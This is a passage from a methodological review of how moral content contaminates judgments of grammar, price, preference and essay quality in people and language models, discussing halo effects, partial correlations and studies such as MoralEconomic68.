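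Conflation and judgments that merely go together both seem to be common. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies and estimated that halo had inflated the correlations between different aspects of performance by 33 per cent in supervisors' ratings and 63 per cent in peers' ratings. A true correlation of .45 would appear as about .60 in supervisors' ratings and .73 in peers'. But after they had allowed for halo and three other sources of error, a general factor still accounted for 60 per cent of the variation, so people who are good at one part of a job do tend to be good at the rest.

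Critics doubt that anyone can reliably separate true halo from illusory halo in ordinary ratings. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, noted that researchers had not agreed on a definition of halo. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) argues that the two kinds remain so mixed up that applied researchers should stop using measures of halo as outcomes. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between the two, so researchers cannot infer one from the other.

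A recent comparison of people and language models supports the critics. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies. Each model's scores for different competencies correlated at between .48 and .79. Good writers are usually good at several things, so Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the correlation that the essays' quality and each rater's severity could explain. The remaining correlation averaged .26 for the language models and .15 for trained people, who had scored different essays, written in English.

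The models therefore seemed to show more halo than people. Sunkavalli then had eleven of them score two sets of the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and now people seemed to show more. The models' median was .19 on one set and .37 on the other, while the two human raters had .36 and .47 on the first set and .53 and .59 on the second. The human scores had not changed, but adding the models to the calculation raised the human figures, which had previously ranged from .00 to .26. An estimate of illusory halo that depends this much on which other raters are included is a poor substitute for using items whose true correlation is zero.

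Tests that use orthogonal items may overstate how much illusory halo raters show with ordinary letters or essays. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988) describes an experiment in which people rated sets of videotapes. The qualities they rated were correlated in some sets and hardly correlated in others. Raters overestimated the correlation only when the true one was small. Illusory halo should therefore be easiest to find in an orthogonal set, where the true correlation is zero.

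### When the moral fact is evidence

An orthogonal design does not stop raters from drawing on what they have learned elsewhere. An editor who has spent years reading misspelled abuse may expect an abusive letter to contain spelling mistakes and look harder for them. That expectation would be reasonable in the newsroom but wrong in a study where abusive letters contain no more mistakes than polite ones.

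A ground truth helps researchers make this distinction in two ways. They can compare each rating with the right answer to see whether the moral content made the ratings less accurate or only different. They can also tell raters the facts that the moral content might be evidence for. In the studies of children left alone, for example, the story could have said that the child was strapped in and the car was locked. If the mother's motive still raised the estimates by as much, an inference that she was careless about such precautions could not explain the increase.

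This method works best for prices. If people know a watch's exact model, that it is genuine, and what shops charge for it, they learn nothing more about its price from the owner's character.

### Removing a third factor

If haste makes people both ruder and worse at spelling, a researcher can measure how long each writer spent on the letter and calculate a partial correlation. This is the correlation between two ratings after subtracting from each what a straight-line relationship with the third factor predicts.

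Suppose the decency and spelling ratings correlate at .40, and each correlates at .60 with the time spent. If time were the only connection between the ratings, they would correlate at .60 × .60, or .36. To get the partial correlation, the researcher subtracts .36 from .40 and divides by the square root of (1 − .60²) × (1 − .60²), which is .64. The result is .04 / .64, or about .06, so almost none of the apparent link between rudeness and bad spelling remains after controlling for time.

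The answer depends on how accurately the researcher measures the third factor. If writers remember their times so badly that the reported times correlate at only .42 with each rating, the same calculation gives a partial correlation of .27. Haste would still explain nearly all of the correlation between the ratings, but the researcher would conclude that something else also linked them.

A researcher can also control for too much. Suppose the researcher controls for how much the editor liked each letter. If abuse makes the editor dislike a letter, and that dislike lowers the spelling mark, then the contamination happens through the dislike. Controlling for the dislike would remove the contamination from the results even though it still affected the marks.

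Descriptions of atrocities and sentences full of errors are both rare, so a language model might give them low ratings because they are unusual rather than because they are immoral or ungrammatical. Cho and colleagues used partial correlation to test this. They measured each sentence's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, perplexity correlated at −.589 with the grammar ratings but at only −.149 with the moral ratings.

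The two sets of ratings correlated at .46 before the adjustment. Cho and colleagues say the ratings remained highly correlated afterwards, but they print the correlation as .0491, which would not be statistically significant with 68 sentences. This is probably a misprint for .491, because their other figures give a partial correlation of about .47. They also rewrote the sentences and selected a set in which perplexity was similar at every level of error, and the ratings still correlated at .40. Rarity is therefore unlikely to explain this model's ratings, though some other third factor could.

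### Changing how the question is asked

To prevent one answer from affecting the next, researchers can put each question to different people, as Cho and colleagues did with their human raters. With a language model, they can put each question in a fresh prompt that doesn't contain the model's earlier answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the models it tests one criterion at a time for this reason.

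When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score all five competencies of an essay in a single reply, the median correlation left over after the statistical adjustment was .31. When each competency had its own prompt, it was .16, and five of the six models improved. So about half of the leftover correlation came from asking for the scores together. Separate prompts can't remove the influence of the content itself, because a model that is asked only about grammar still has to process the sentence about the abandoned children.

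If a question is unclear, researchers need to reword it rather than try to separate the judgments. To get judgments of price, Cho and colleagues asked models to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good". A model or a person could take this as a question about the object, the sentence or the whole scene. Even a clear definition may not be enough, because *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of language models as evaluators, cites evidence that models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions.

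A better test would ask the question in several ways, including one that leaves little to interpret, such as "How many dollars would a shop charge for this watch?" If immoral scenes lowered the answers to the vague question but not to this one, the model would be able to distinguish price from morality, and the vague wording would explain the effect. If the effect appeared with every wording, ambiguity would be a much weaker explanation.

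Participants guessing the study's aim is mainly a problem in studies of people. Researchers can disguise the purpose, as Eskine and colleagues did by presenting the drink as market research, and they can show each person only one version so that nobody notices what varies. They can also pay for accuracy. If participants earn a dollar for every price they estimate to within 10 per cent, anyone who gives a low price to show disapproval of the owner, or to help the researcher, loses money. A low estimate would then be more likely to reflect what the person believes.

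Money doesn't help with this for a language model, but the researcher can hide the judgment inside a different task. For example, the model could correct each sentence, and the researcher could count the corrections. This would also show whether a low grammar rating reflects a mistake about the grammar, because a model that changes nothing in the rest-stop sentence has found no errors in it.

### Several traits measured in several ways

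Comparing a rating with a count of corrections is a simple version of a method psychologists have used since 1959. Thorndike had inferred halo from correlations that seemed too high, such as one of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, thought such correlations were not enough evidence. Two ratings may agree because the traits are similar or because the same method produced both, and researchers can only tell which by measuring more than one trait in more than one way. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of all the resulting correlations.

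One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, who measured traits using ratings by other pupils and a word-association test. These are the figures for courtesy and honesty, with reliabilities (how consistently each measure gives the same result) in brackets.

| | Peers: courtesy | Peers: honesty | Test: courtesy | Test: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers: courtesy | (.82) | | | |
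| Peers: honesty | .74 | (.80) | | |
| Test: courtesy | .13 | .14 | (.28) | |
| Test: honesty | .06 | .12 | .27 | (.38) |

If the peer ratings and the test both measured courtesy, the two courtesy scores should correlate substantially. They should also correlate more highly with each other than either does with honesty, whichever method measured honesty. And the traits should be related in much the same way under both methods. But the courtesy scores correlate at only .13, slightly less than the .14 between test courtesy and peer-rated honesty. The peers' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at .74, which is almost as high as the reliability of each set of ratings, so pupils seem to have been recording a general opinion of one another.

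The .74 alone might suggest that polite children are honest. The .13 is probably too low, though, because the word-association test was very unreliable, and an unreliable measure can't correlate highly with anything. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original method for mixing real relationships with measurement error in this way, and for having no formal statistical tests. It proposes measuring each trait with several questions, so that researchers can estimate the error and remove it. A rough correction using the reliabilities in the table raises the .13 to about .27 and the .74 to about .91, so the peer ratings still fail.

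The same reasoning applies to moral contamination. Suppose a model's grammar ratings correlate with the morality of the acts described, but the number of corrections it makes does not. Morality would then be affecting how the model uses the rating scale, but not its ability to recognise errors. If both measures correlated with morality, its ability to recognise errors would be affected too.

### How much room the correlations leave

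When two attributes are orthogonal, each accounts for a separate share of the variation in a rating, equal to its squared correlation with that rating. The two squared correlations therefore add up to at most 1.

If a rater's grammar marks correlate at .96 with the sentences' true grammar, then true grammar accounts for about 92% of the variance in the marks (.96 squared). That leaves 8% for everything else, including carelessness. Even if morality accounted for all of that 8%, its correlation with the marks could be no higher than about .28, the square root of .08.

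GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, is a real example of such a rater. Its grammar ratings correlated at .96 with people's grammar ratings and at .09 with their moral ratings. People's grammar and moral ratings of Cho and colleagues' sentences are slightly correlated (r = .05), so the true ceiling is a little higher, at about .33, which is still well above the model's .09.

A less accurate rater has more room for moral influence. Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, produced grammar ratings that correlated at .48 with people's grammar ratings and at .37 with their moral ratings. Grammar accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in the model's ratings and morality for about 14 per cent, which leaves more than 60 per cent for other things, so the model is not very good at this task. Interpreting a correlation with morality therefore requires knowing the correlation with grammar,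 and it also helps to know how many points a correct sentence loses when it describes something bad.

### Integral and separable dimensions

Correct answers can also conceal an influence, because a rater may need effort to ignore irrelevant content. Garner and Morton (1969), in *Perceptual Independence*, distinguish two meanings of independence. In the first, two sets of responses have zero correlation. In the second, people perform as well on one dimension as they would if the second dimension were not involved.

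Garner's later experiments tested independence in the performance sense by timing people. *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces* describes a version in which people decide as fast as they can whether a face is happy or angry, while trying to ignore the face's gender. In the baseline block, all the faces are of one gender. In the filtering block, gender varies at random. In a third block, gender is paired with emotion, for example with every man angry and every woman happy.

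If people take longer in the filtering block than in the baseline block, they have failed to ignore gender. Psychologists call this Garner interference. Two dimensions are integral if people can't attend to one without interference from the other, and separable if they can. The brightness and saturation of a colour are a standard example of integral dimensions, while the colour and shape of a printed figure are usually separable. Burns (2014) explains in *The Many Faces of Garner Interference* that people should also respond faster when two integral dimensions vary together, because either one then gives the answer.

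A researcher could test morality and grammar in the same way, by asking people to press a key as soon as they know whether a sentence is grammatical. In one block, all the sentences would describe good acts, and in another, good and bad acts would be mixed at random. Slower answers in the mixed block would mean that people could not ignore whether the acts were good or bad. Cho and colleagues' participants rated grammar on a slider without time pressure, so their nearly uncontaminated ratings don't show whether morality and grammar are separable in Garner's sense.

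### Influence in one direction

Gemma 2 9B's grammar ratings followed the morality of the acts to some extent, but its moral ratings hardly followed the grammar. Its moral ratings correlated at .91 with people's moral ratings and at only .05 with people's grammar ratings. Cho and colleagues found the same asymmetry in other models that mixed grammar and morality.

Grammatical errors did not lower the model's moral ratings, which is evidence against explanations that predict an influence in both directions. If the model just gave low ratings to unfamiliar sentences, errors should have lowered its moral ratings too. They should also have done so under the simplest form of conflation, in which the model uses a single scale of goodness for every question, so that an act of charity described in broken English seems less charitable. A more plausible form of conflation is that the model can judge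 morality on its own but includes some of that judgment when the question is about grammar.

The limit on squared correlations accounts for part of the asymmetry in the more accurate models. In several of them, moral ratings correlated at .98 with people's, so those ratings could not have correlated with grammar above about .20. For Gemma 2 9B the limit was about .41, so it does not explain why the observed correlation was only .05.

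The moral question may have been easier. In *Discriminability effect on Garner interference*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2013) studied a similar asymmetry in how people recognise faces. Earlier experiments had often found that a person's identity interferes with judging their expression, but rarely the reverse. Some researchers took this to mean that people recognise identity independently of expression.

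Wang and colleagues suspected that the expressions in those experiments had just been harder to tell apart than the identities. In their first experiment, students saw two men, one with a long face and one with a round face, who each looked happy or angry with the mouth closed. Students took 46 milliseconds longer to judge expression when identity varied, but only 6 milliseconds longer to judge identity when expression varied. When Wang and colleagues made the faces similar and the expressions obvious, expression interfered with judgments of identity instead. Each interfered with the other when both judgments were hard, and neither did when both were easy. The groups were small, with twelve students for each judgment in the first experiment, but the four results fit together well.

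The moral differences between Cho and colleagues' sentences are very large, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, while a correct sentence and one with an error can differ by a single letter. A fairer comparison would use milder acts, such as returning or keeping a borrowed umbrella, and more obvious errors. If grammar then influenced the moral ratings, the original asymmetry would have come more from the grammatical differences being harder to notice than from anything special about moral content.

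### What an intervention adds

Changing the act in a sentence while keeping the number of errors the same is already an intervention, and a good way to establish that moral content affects the grammar rating. But it doesn't show how. The act might affect the rating through the model's moral judgment of it, or through something else that comes with the act, such as violent vocabulary.

Researchers can also change a language model's computation directly. Cho and colleagues used ablation, which here meant reversing the part of a model's internal activity that tracks morality while the model rated grammar. If the ratings then follow the grammatical errors more closely, moral information was probably distorting the ratings. If the ratings stay the same, the cause is probably something else. Researchers also need to check a task unrelated to value, such as judging the size of animals, in case the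 change has disrupted the model generally.

Researchers can't remove a person's moral knowledge during a grammar test, but they can change the person's reasons for answering. Someone who gives low price estimates to express disapproval should stop when paid for accuracy. Someone who confuses moral and financial worth would keep doing so and lose money, at least until feedback revealed the mistake.

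### A checklist for reading or designing a study

1. Find the standard that makes an answer right, and get the right answer for every item.
2. Vary moral content independently of that standard.
3. Ask about morality and the other quality separately, using different people or fresh prompts.
4. Name the standard in the question, then try other wordings and at least one other way of measuring the judgment.
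5. Give raters the facts for which the moral content might be evidence.
6. Measure likely third factors, and match the items on them or calculate partial correlations.
7. With people, disguise the aim and pay for accuracy.
8. Check for influence in both directions, using items that make the two judgments about equally hard.
9. Intervene on the suspected cause, with an unrelated task as a control.

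## Do language models price objects lower in immoral scenes?

Anyone can look up a shop price, so price is at least as objective a standard as a count of grammatical errors. To test whether moral content affects models' price judgments, Cho and colleagues wrote a second set of 68 sentences, MoralEconomic68. It uses the same 17 actions as their grammar set, but each sentence also mentions an object that is irrelevant to whether the action is right or wrong.

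The narrator who donates a kidney, for example, notices a watch on the nurse's wrist. Each action appears with four versions of its object, from cheap to expensive, so the watch is a Casio F-91W ($25), a Seiko Presage ($450), an Omega Speedmaster ($7,500) or a Patek Philippe. The narrator who sells counterfeit cancer medication stands next to a wall clock, which costs $25 if it is from IKEA and $1,599 if it is a Howard Miller. Cho and colleagues looked up the prices online. Price and morality are almost uncorrelated across the set (r = .05).

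The sentences name the exact product, which largely rules out reasonable inferences from the scene to the price.

The prompt describes the model as an "expert judge of the economic and monetary value of objects". The model must give a rating based on "the value of the purchasable good involved in the scenario", from -10 for a value near $0 to +10 for $1,000,000 or more. The prompt doesn't specify how to space the values in between. With even spacing, each point is worth $50,000, and the Casio and the Omega both belong at about -10. If the scale instead starts at $1 and each tenfold increase in price adds the same number of points, the Casio belongs at about -5 and the Omega at about +3.

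Cho and colleagues compared the ratings with the logarithm of the retail price, which matches the second approach. A model that spaced its ratings evenly by price could therefore price every object correctly and still get only a moderate correlation.

### What the price ratings follow

The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Correlation of price ratings with morality | Correlation of price ratings with log retail price |
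|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .89 | .15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .89 | .03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .73 | .30 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | .46 | .61 |
| GPT-4o mini | .00 | .48 |
| Gemini 2.0 | −.04 | .41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −.01 | .96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .00 | .94 |

Morality accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in the price ratings from OLMo, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, while price accounts for about 2 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rated the same objects almost exactly in line with their prices, whatever the narrator was doing.

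As with grammar, the influence went in only one direction. The models' moral ratings were unrelated to the object's price, so the models did not rate the kidney donation as more virtuous when the nurse wore a Patek Philippe.

In several model families, the smallest version had the strongest correlation with morality. It fell from .89 in Gemma 3 4B to .14 in Gemma 3 27B, and from .28 in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to about zero in Gemini 2.5 Pro. But across all the models, size was almost unrelated to the effect (r = −.08). Later versions were not always better. Mistral Small 24B had a correlation of .24, while its successors, Mistral Small 3.2 and Mistral Small 4, had .63 and .67.

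A model's price ratings can correlate strongly with morality even when its grammar ratings don't. Qwen3 14B's grammar ratings correlated with morality at only .11, but its price ratings correlated at .76. Gemma 3 27B had the opposite pattern, with .40 for grammar and .14 for price. This is hard to explain if a model uses one general scale of goodness for every question, because morality should then affect both judgments.

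These correlations don't show how many points an object loses in an immoral scene. If a model gives every object nearly the same rating, a drop of half a point could produce a correlation of .89. Cho and colleagues also report some figures inconsistently. For Mistral Small 24B, the correlation with price is .68 in their tables and .37 in their main text. They describe the morality column as a comparison both with people's moral ratings and with the model's own. This makes little difference, because for nearly all the models, moral ratings of these actions correlate at about .98 with people's.

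### Do models use the scene when they don't know the price?

A model that has no information about what a Howard Miller clock costs must base its estimate on the rest of the sentence, so it might give a low number because the sentence is unpleasant. That would still be moral contamination, but the cause would be a lack of price information rather than conflation of moral and financial worth.

The pattern across models seems to support this explanation. Every model whose ratings correlated above .8 with price had ratings that correlated at .14 or less with morality. The two correlations are themselves correlated at about −.83, so models that are worse at pricing tend to give ratings that follow morality more.

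However, this pattern arises partly because, as with grammar, accurate ratings mathematically leave little room for moral influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's .96 for price limits the correlation between its price ratings and morality to about .3. The less accurate models are more informative, because their pricing errors could come from moral influence or from something else.

GPT-4o mini's and Gemini 2.0's ratings correlated with price at .48 and .41. That left it possible for them to correlate with morality at around .9, but those correlations were about zero. Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 4 were about as accurate on price, both at .45, yet their ratings correlated with morality at .56 and .67. Poor pricing is therefore not enough to produce a correlation with morality.

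The ignorance explanation could still hold if GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 had accurate price information but spaced the scale evenly by price. That would lower their correlation with the logarithm of price without making them examples of ignorance. Their ratings of the four watches would help to settle this. Even spacing should put the Casio, the Seiko and the Omega all at about -10, while ignorance would be more likely to produce ratings in no sensible order.

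Activations inside Qwen2.5 7B also provide evidence against ignorance of prices. Cho and colleagues found a direction in these activations that separates expensive things from cheap ones. When the model processed a separate list of objects with known prices, their positions along this direction correlated with price at .77. The model therefore had considerable information about what things cost, although its ratings of objects in scenes correlated with price at only .30. But the listed objects may have been easier to price than those in the scenes. Cho and colleagues found the direction using contrasts as large as a Gulfstream jet and a paper aeroplane, which a model can tell apart without knowing what a Seiko watch costs.

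Reversing the direction that tracks morality raised the correlation between the model's ratings and price from .20 to as much as .55. This change gave the model no new information about prices, so a lack of information can't fully explain its inaccurate ratings.

### Names, clothes and stated prices

A more direct test would give the model the price and check whether the scene still affects its valuation. Nobody seems to have tried this with moral content, but Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) did so with sellers' names in *What's in a Name?*. They asked GPT-4 how much to offer for a bicycle, a car or a house, using 40 names that Americans tend to perceive as Black or white and as male or female. They asked each question 100 times per name.

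When the question gave no details about the item, GPT-4 suggested much lower offers for a bicycle or car if the seller had a name common among Black people. Sellers with women's names also got lower offers than those with men's names. These gaps usually shrank when the question included the make, model and year, though they often remained significant. They almost disappeared when it also included an estimated value, such as $500 for a particular Trek bicycle. Five other models gave similar results.

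The seller's name mattered most when the prompt gave the least information about the object, as the ignorance explanation predicts. Houses were an exception, because adding a description and location created a racial gap. Some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Extra information can therefore introduce a new basis for stereotyping. When a question states the object's value, the model can base its offer on that figure without judging the object.

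*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) found that a buyer's name had very little effect on the opening price recommended for a car by Jev, a model that chooses between options instead of writing text. Across 25,000 responses, the only clear racial difference was $12.30, between Black and white buyers when the question stated their race. However, Jev had to choose from ten prices between $28,750 and $30,895. Like the estimated value in the bicycle question, these options already gave the model an approximate price, and their narrow range left little room for a large difference.

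Much larger effects appear when a model has to price something it can't identify. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, photographed a $2.43 necklace with no visible brand in several settings and asked models to price it. Four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, priced the necklace 1.9 to 3.3 times higher when someone in formal clothes wore it than when it lay flat with no person in the picture.

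Lee also described the settings in words. All six models in this test priced the earrings 2.2 to 3.9 times higher in the formal setting than in a recycling yard. The yard version also described the earrings differently, which may explain some of the gap.

Formal clothes are reasonable evidence of an unfamiliar necklace's price, since people who wear tailored blazers may well buy more expensive jewellery. But when Lee told the models to disregard the clothing and setting, Claude Fable 5 still priced the necklace 2.6 times as high in the formal photograph as in the yard photograph, compared with 3.3 times without the instruction. The other three models showed no clear change. The exact ratios are uncertain because the study used one necklace and about ten answers per model for each photograph.

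None of these three studies varied anyone's moral conduct, but they suggest that a model's success with named watches and pianos may not carry over to objects it can't identify. They also suggest adding sentences to MoralEconomic68 that state the price, as in "a Casio F-91W, which sells for $25". If the immoral scenes still lowered the ratings, the reason could not be that the model didn't know the price.

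A less obvious hint would be to list the prices of similar watches and let the model work out the price of this one. *LLP* (2025) found that models priced goods for online sale more accurately when they could see similar products.

### A rating of the object or the scene?

The prompt asks models to "rate the sentence", so some may have judged the events as a whole. OLMo's .89 looks very much like the result of doing so.

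Even a model that tries to price an item for sale may choose the wrong one. The counterfeit medication is for sale but worthless as medicine. In another sentence, the narrator crashes into an ex-partner's car, which is next to a Ferrari in one version and a Honda Civic in another. A model that prices the damaged car should give a low figure, and much the same figure in all four versions. Its ratings would then be low in an immoral scene and unrelated to the listed price, even though morality had not influenced them.

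Most of the scenes have no such second object, so this can't explain a correlation as high as .89. The wording didn't confuse every model either, since several reached correlations above .9 with price. Weaker models may still be more likely to misread the wording.

Another difficulty is that each action always appears with the same type of object. Scenes about adopting children always include a piano, for example, and scenes about an attack always include headphones. If a model overvalues pianos and undervalues headphones, its errors will correlate with morality by coincidence. With only 17 actions, a few such coincidences could affect the result.

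The scenes also differ in who owns the object. The narrator wears "my" shoes or "my" shirt in some of the moral and neutral scenes, but never claims to own the object in an immoral one. Possessions may get higher ratings than things that are just nearby.

Putting each object in different scenes would solve both problems. For example, a nurse, a thief and a passenger in an elevator could each wear the same Casio. Each object should also appear without a scene, as Lee's necklace did, to give a baseline rating.

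### The missing human ratings

Cho and colleagues conclude that moral value has too much influence on models' price judgments "relative to human norms". People had rated the sentences for grammar, but for price the study compared the models only with retail prices. That comparison shows that some models' price ratings are inaccurate and vary with the scene's morality, but it can't show that people would do better.

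Few shoppers know what a Kiton shirt costs, and most would probably fall well short of Gemini 2.5 Pro's .96. If uncertainty makes a judge more open to moral influence, immoral scenes could affect people's price estimates a lot. Stellar and Willer found a moral effect even for groceries, which are much more familiar than Swiss watches. Their participants thought that $50 linked to a labour lawsuit would buy fewer groceries.

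A human control would use the same sentences and instructions, with about 40 ratings per sentence, as in the grammar study. Each person would see each action only once, with one of its four objects, and would answer without looking up prices. A second group would rate the objects without the scenes, to show how much people know about the prices. A third group would read the scenes but estimate the shop price in dollars, and would be paid for accuracy. Their estimates would show whether immoral scenes change what people believe about the price.

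Averaging 40 people's ratings removes much of the random variation between them, which can make both correlations higher than they are for any one person. Researchers should therefore compare each model with individual people as well as with the average, particularly people who are about as accurate as the model on price.

Qwen2.5 7B, for example, should be compared with people whose ratings correlate at about .30 with price. If those people's ratings correlated at .10 with morality, the model's .73 would be far above the human figure. If their ratings also correlated with morality at around .70, the model would be making about the same mistake as people who know equally little about prices.

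## Does moral content sway models' preferences and their grading of other qualities?

We can check a model's rating of a watch's price against the shop price. Preferences are harder to assess because a moral reason can be a good reason to prefer something. A chatbot can reasonably recommend an honest caterer over one that cheats its staff, but the cheating is irrelevant to whose lasagne tastes better.

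Moral influence on a preference counts as contamination only when the question specifies a non-moral standard, such as taste or clarity. "Which essay is better?" doesn't specify one, since a reader may reasonably think that cruelty makes an essay worse.

### Good conduct and good luck

In an early test from 2023, *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff tried to extract two scores from GPT-3.5's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One score was for moral value and the other was for hedonic value, meaning how good something is for the person it happens to. They could separate both from an unrelated control attribute, but not from each other. For example, "winning the lottery" got a high moral score and "losing my wallet" got a low one.

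In this result, good or bad luck changed the moral score, which is the reverse of moral contamination. The researchers also calculated the scores from embeddings. If they had asked GPT-3.5 whether it is wrong to lose a wallet, its answer might well have been no.

Some overlap may also be harmless. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that features overlap inside language models much as they do in human language. People call both luck and conduct "good" or "bad", so a model that learned from their writing would probably represent the two similarly.

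### When a value and a style point to different choices

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what models infer from a person's preferences. Each prompt showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices that an imaginary user had made between two AI tools. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that avoided harm and used formal language to one that promoted justice and used informal language. The model then had to predict which tool the user would choose when the styles were swapped, so that the tool that avoided harm used informal language and the one that promoted justice used formal language.

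The nine models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the value in only 30 per cent of about 105,000 predictions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The rate for individual models ranged from 23 to 40 per cent, and seeing more examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to go by the value raised the average to 33 per cent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features.

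Style explained the user's past choices just as well as the value did, so predicting by style wasn't a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested people, who chose the option that matched the user's value 91 per cent of the time, but these people already knew what the value was. Models also did well when the prompt named the values. The study didn't test people on the original task, so we can't tell whether they would have noticed the value or the style.

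In the benchmark, models gave another criterion too much weight at the expense of the moral one. This is nearly the opposite of what Cho and colleagues found when models rated grammar and price, so moral content evidently doesn't dominate every judgment a model makes.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tested whether changing one of a model's values changes the others. They built a set of 29,568 items, each with a social situation and an action that expressed or went against a value such as security, benevolence or hedonism. Four models judged actions on a five-point scale before and after the researchers tried to shift one value, in the simplest version by adding two, four or eight examples to the prompt. The target value moved by as much as 0.83 on a scale from -1 to 1, but in GPT-4o mini one target moved 0.18 in the wrong direction.

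Chen and Shen then measured how far shifts in the ten values rose and fell together across situations. This score stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 in all the prompting tests, however much the target had moved. They conclude that similar gains on a target can have different side effects. But the formula they print can't give scores this low, because each value correlates perfectly with itself, which makes the score at least 1. If they left out those self-correlations, a score of 0.12 means that the shifts in two different values typically correlated at only about .04, making them almost independent.

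Either way, the experiment measured changes among values. To test for contamination, a researcher would have to strengthen a moral value such as benevolence and check whether the model's ratings of clarity or taste also changed.

### Graders that mix up criteria

Grading can set a non-moral standard more clearly, because a rubric can name the quality to assess. Models still mix up criteria, even when morality isn't involved. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites evidence that they often confuse fluency with relevance. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a halo effect in models, which it calls "criteria entanglement bias". The effect is most evident when models score creative writing and similar work on several criteria.

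*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether writing style affects marks when it shouldn't. A Llama model marked essays 1.90 points lower out of 10 when the wording was informal, and a Qwen model marked them 1.20 points lower, despite instructions meant to prevent this. Informal wording made little difference to marks in maths and programming, where answers are easier to check. This fits the idea that a clear standard protects a judgment from irrelevant influences.

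Models also differ in how harshly they mark. Sunkavalli found that twelve models' marks for Brazilian essays correlated about equally well with human marks (.47 to .56), but the models' averages differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. A low mark for a hateful essay therefore means little until we know how the same model marks an inoffensive one. Averaging several marks from one model doesn't solve this, because it makes the mark more consistent but not more accurate.

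*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the position a text defends affects how it is graded. Models wrote arguments for and against their own earlier answers, and another model compared them. That model tended to choose the arguments against the writer's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. But the two sides were different texts, so those arguments may have been better written.

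Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a test that would help here in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A valid judge should give the same verdict after an edit that preserves the quality being judged, and a different verdict after a small edit that changes it. The second condition is needed because a grader that gave every essay four out of six would meet the first but be useless.

To apply this to morality, a researcher could rewrite an essay in favour of sheltering refugees to argue for abusing them, keeping the structure and sentence length the same. A second version would keep the original position but put the paragraphs in a confusing order. Only the second version should get a lower mark for clarity. No one seems to have published this direct test.

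### Do hateful essays get lower marks?

The closest study is *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026). Kim and colleagues wanted graders to penalise harmful essays and suspected that existing graders did not. They had the language models Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B write essays on 50 sensitive topics from the IELTS English exam, such as quotas for women on company boards. They then selected 190 essays that contained discrimination, hate speech or a defence of wrongdoing, and 100 ordinary argumentative essays.

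Four language models gave each essay an overall mark from 1 to 6, as did four older scoring systems trained on real IELTS essays.

| Grader | Argumentative essays | Harmful essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.83 | 2.99 | −1.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.78 | 3.24 | −1.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.84 | 3.78 | −1.06 |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.66 | 3.74 | −0.92 |
| PAES (older system) | 4.74 | 4.78 | +0.04 |
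| Hi att (older system) | 4.32 | 4.65 | +0.33 |
| PMAES (older system) | 4.14 | 4.58 | +0.44 |
| NPCR (older system) | 4.02 | 4.53 | +0.51 |

In Kim and colleagues' results, all four language models gave harmful essays clearly lower marks, and only the older systems did not. This contradicts their conclusion that language models typically overlook harmful content when they mark essays.

A detailed rubric that didn't mention ethics reduced the difference to 0.89 for Mistral and 0.69 for Qwen2, but didn't reduce it for either Llama model. When the researchers added an instruction to rescore harmful essays, the difference grew for every model, reaching 2.86 for Llama 3.1. With this instruction, the models' marks for real IELTS essays also agreed slightly better with human marks. Kim and colleagues suggest that teachers take ethics into account when they mark, but the improvement was very small,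 and being told to rescore may have helped by itself.

This result concerns morality but doesn't show contamination. An overall mark can reflect moral reasons, and a sweeping claim about a race is a bad argument as well as a hateful one. The harmful essays may also have been worse in other ways, since some of the prompts that produced them asked the model to write like "a terrible student" or like 4chan, an internet forum. When Qwen2 didn't refuse a request for a harmful essay, it nearly always produced an ordinary one, whereas Mistral usually produced a harmful one. Most of the harmful essays therefore probably came from Mistral, so the two groups may differ in which model wrote them as well as in what they argue.

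The older systems scored the harmful essays at least as highly as the others, which is some evidence against a difference in quality. But these systems may not detect weak arguments.

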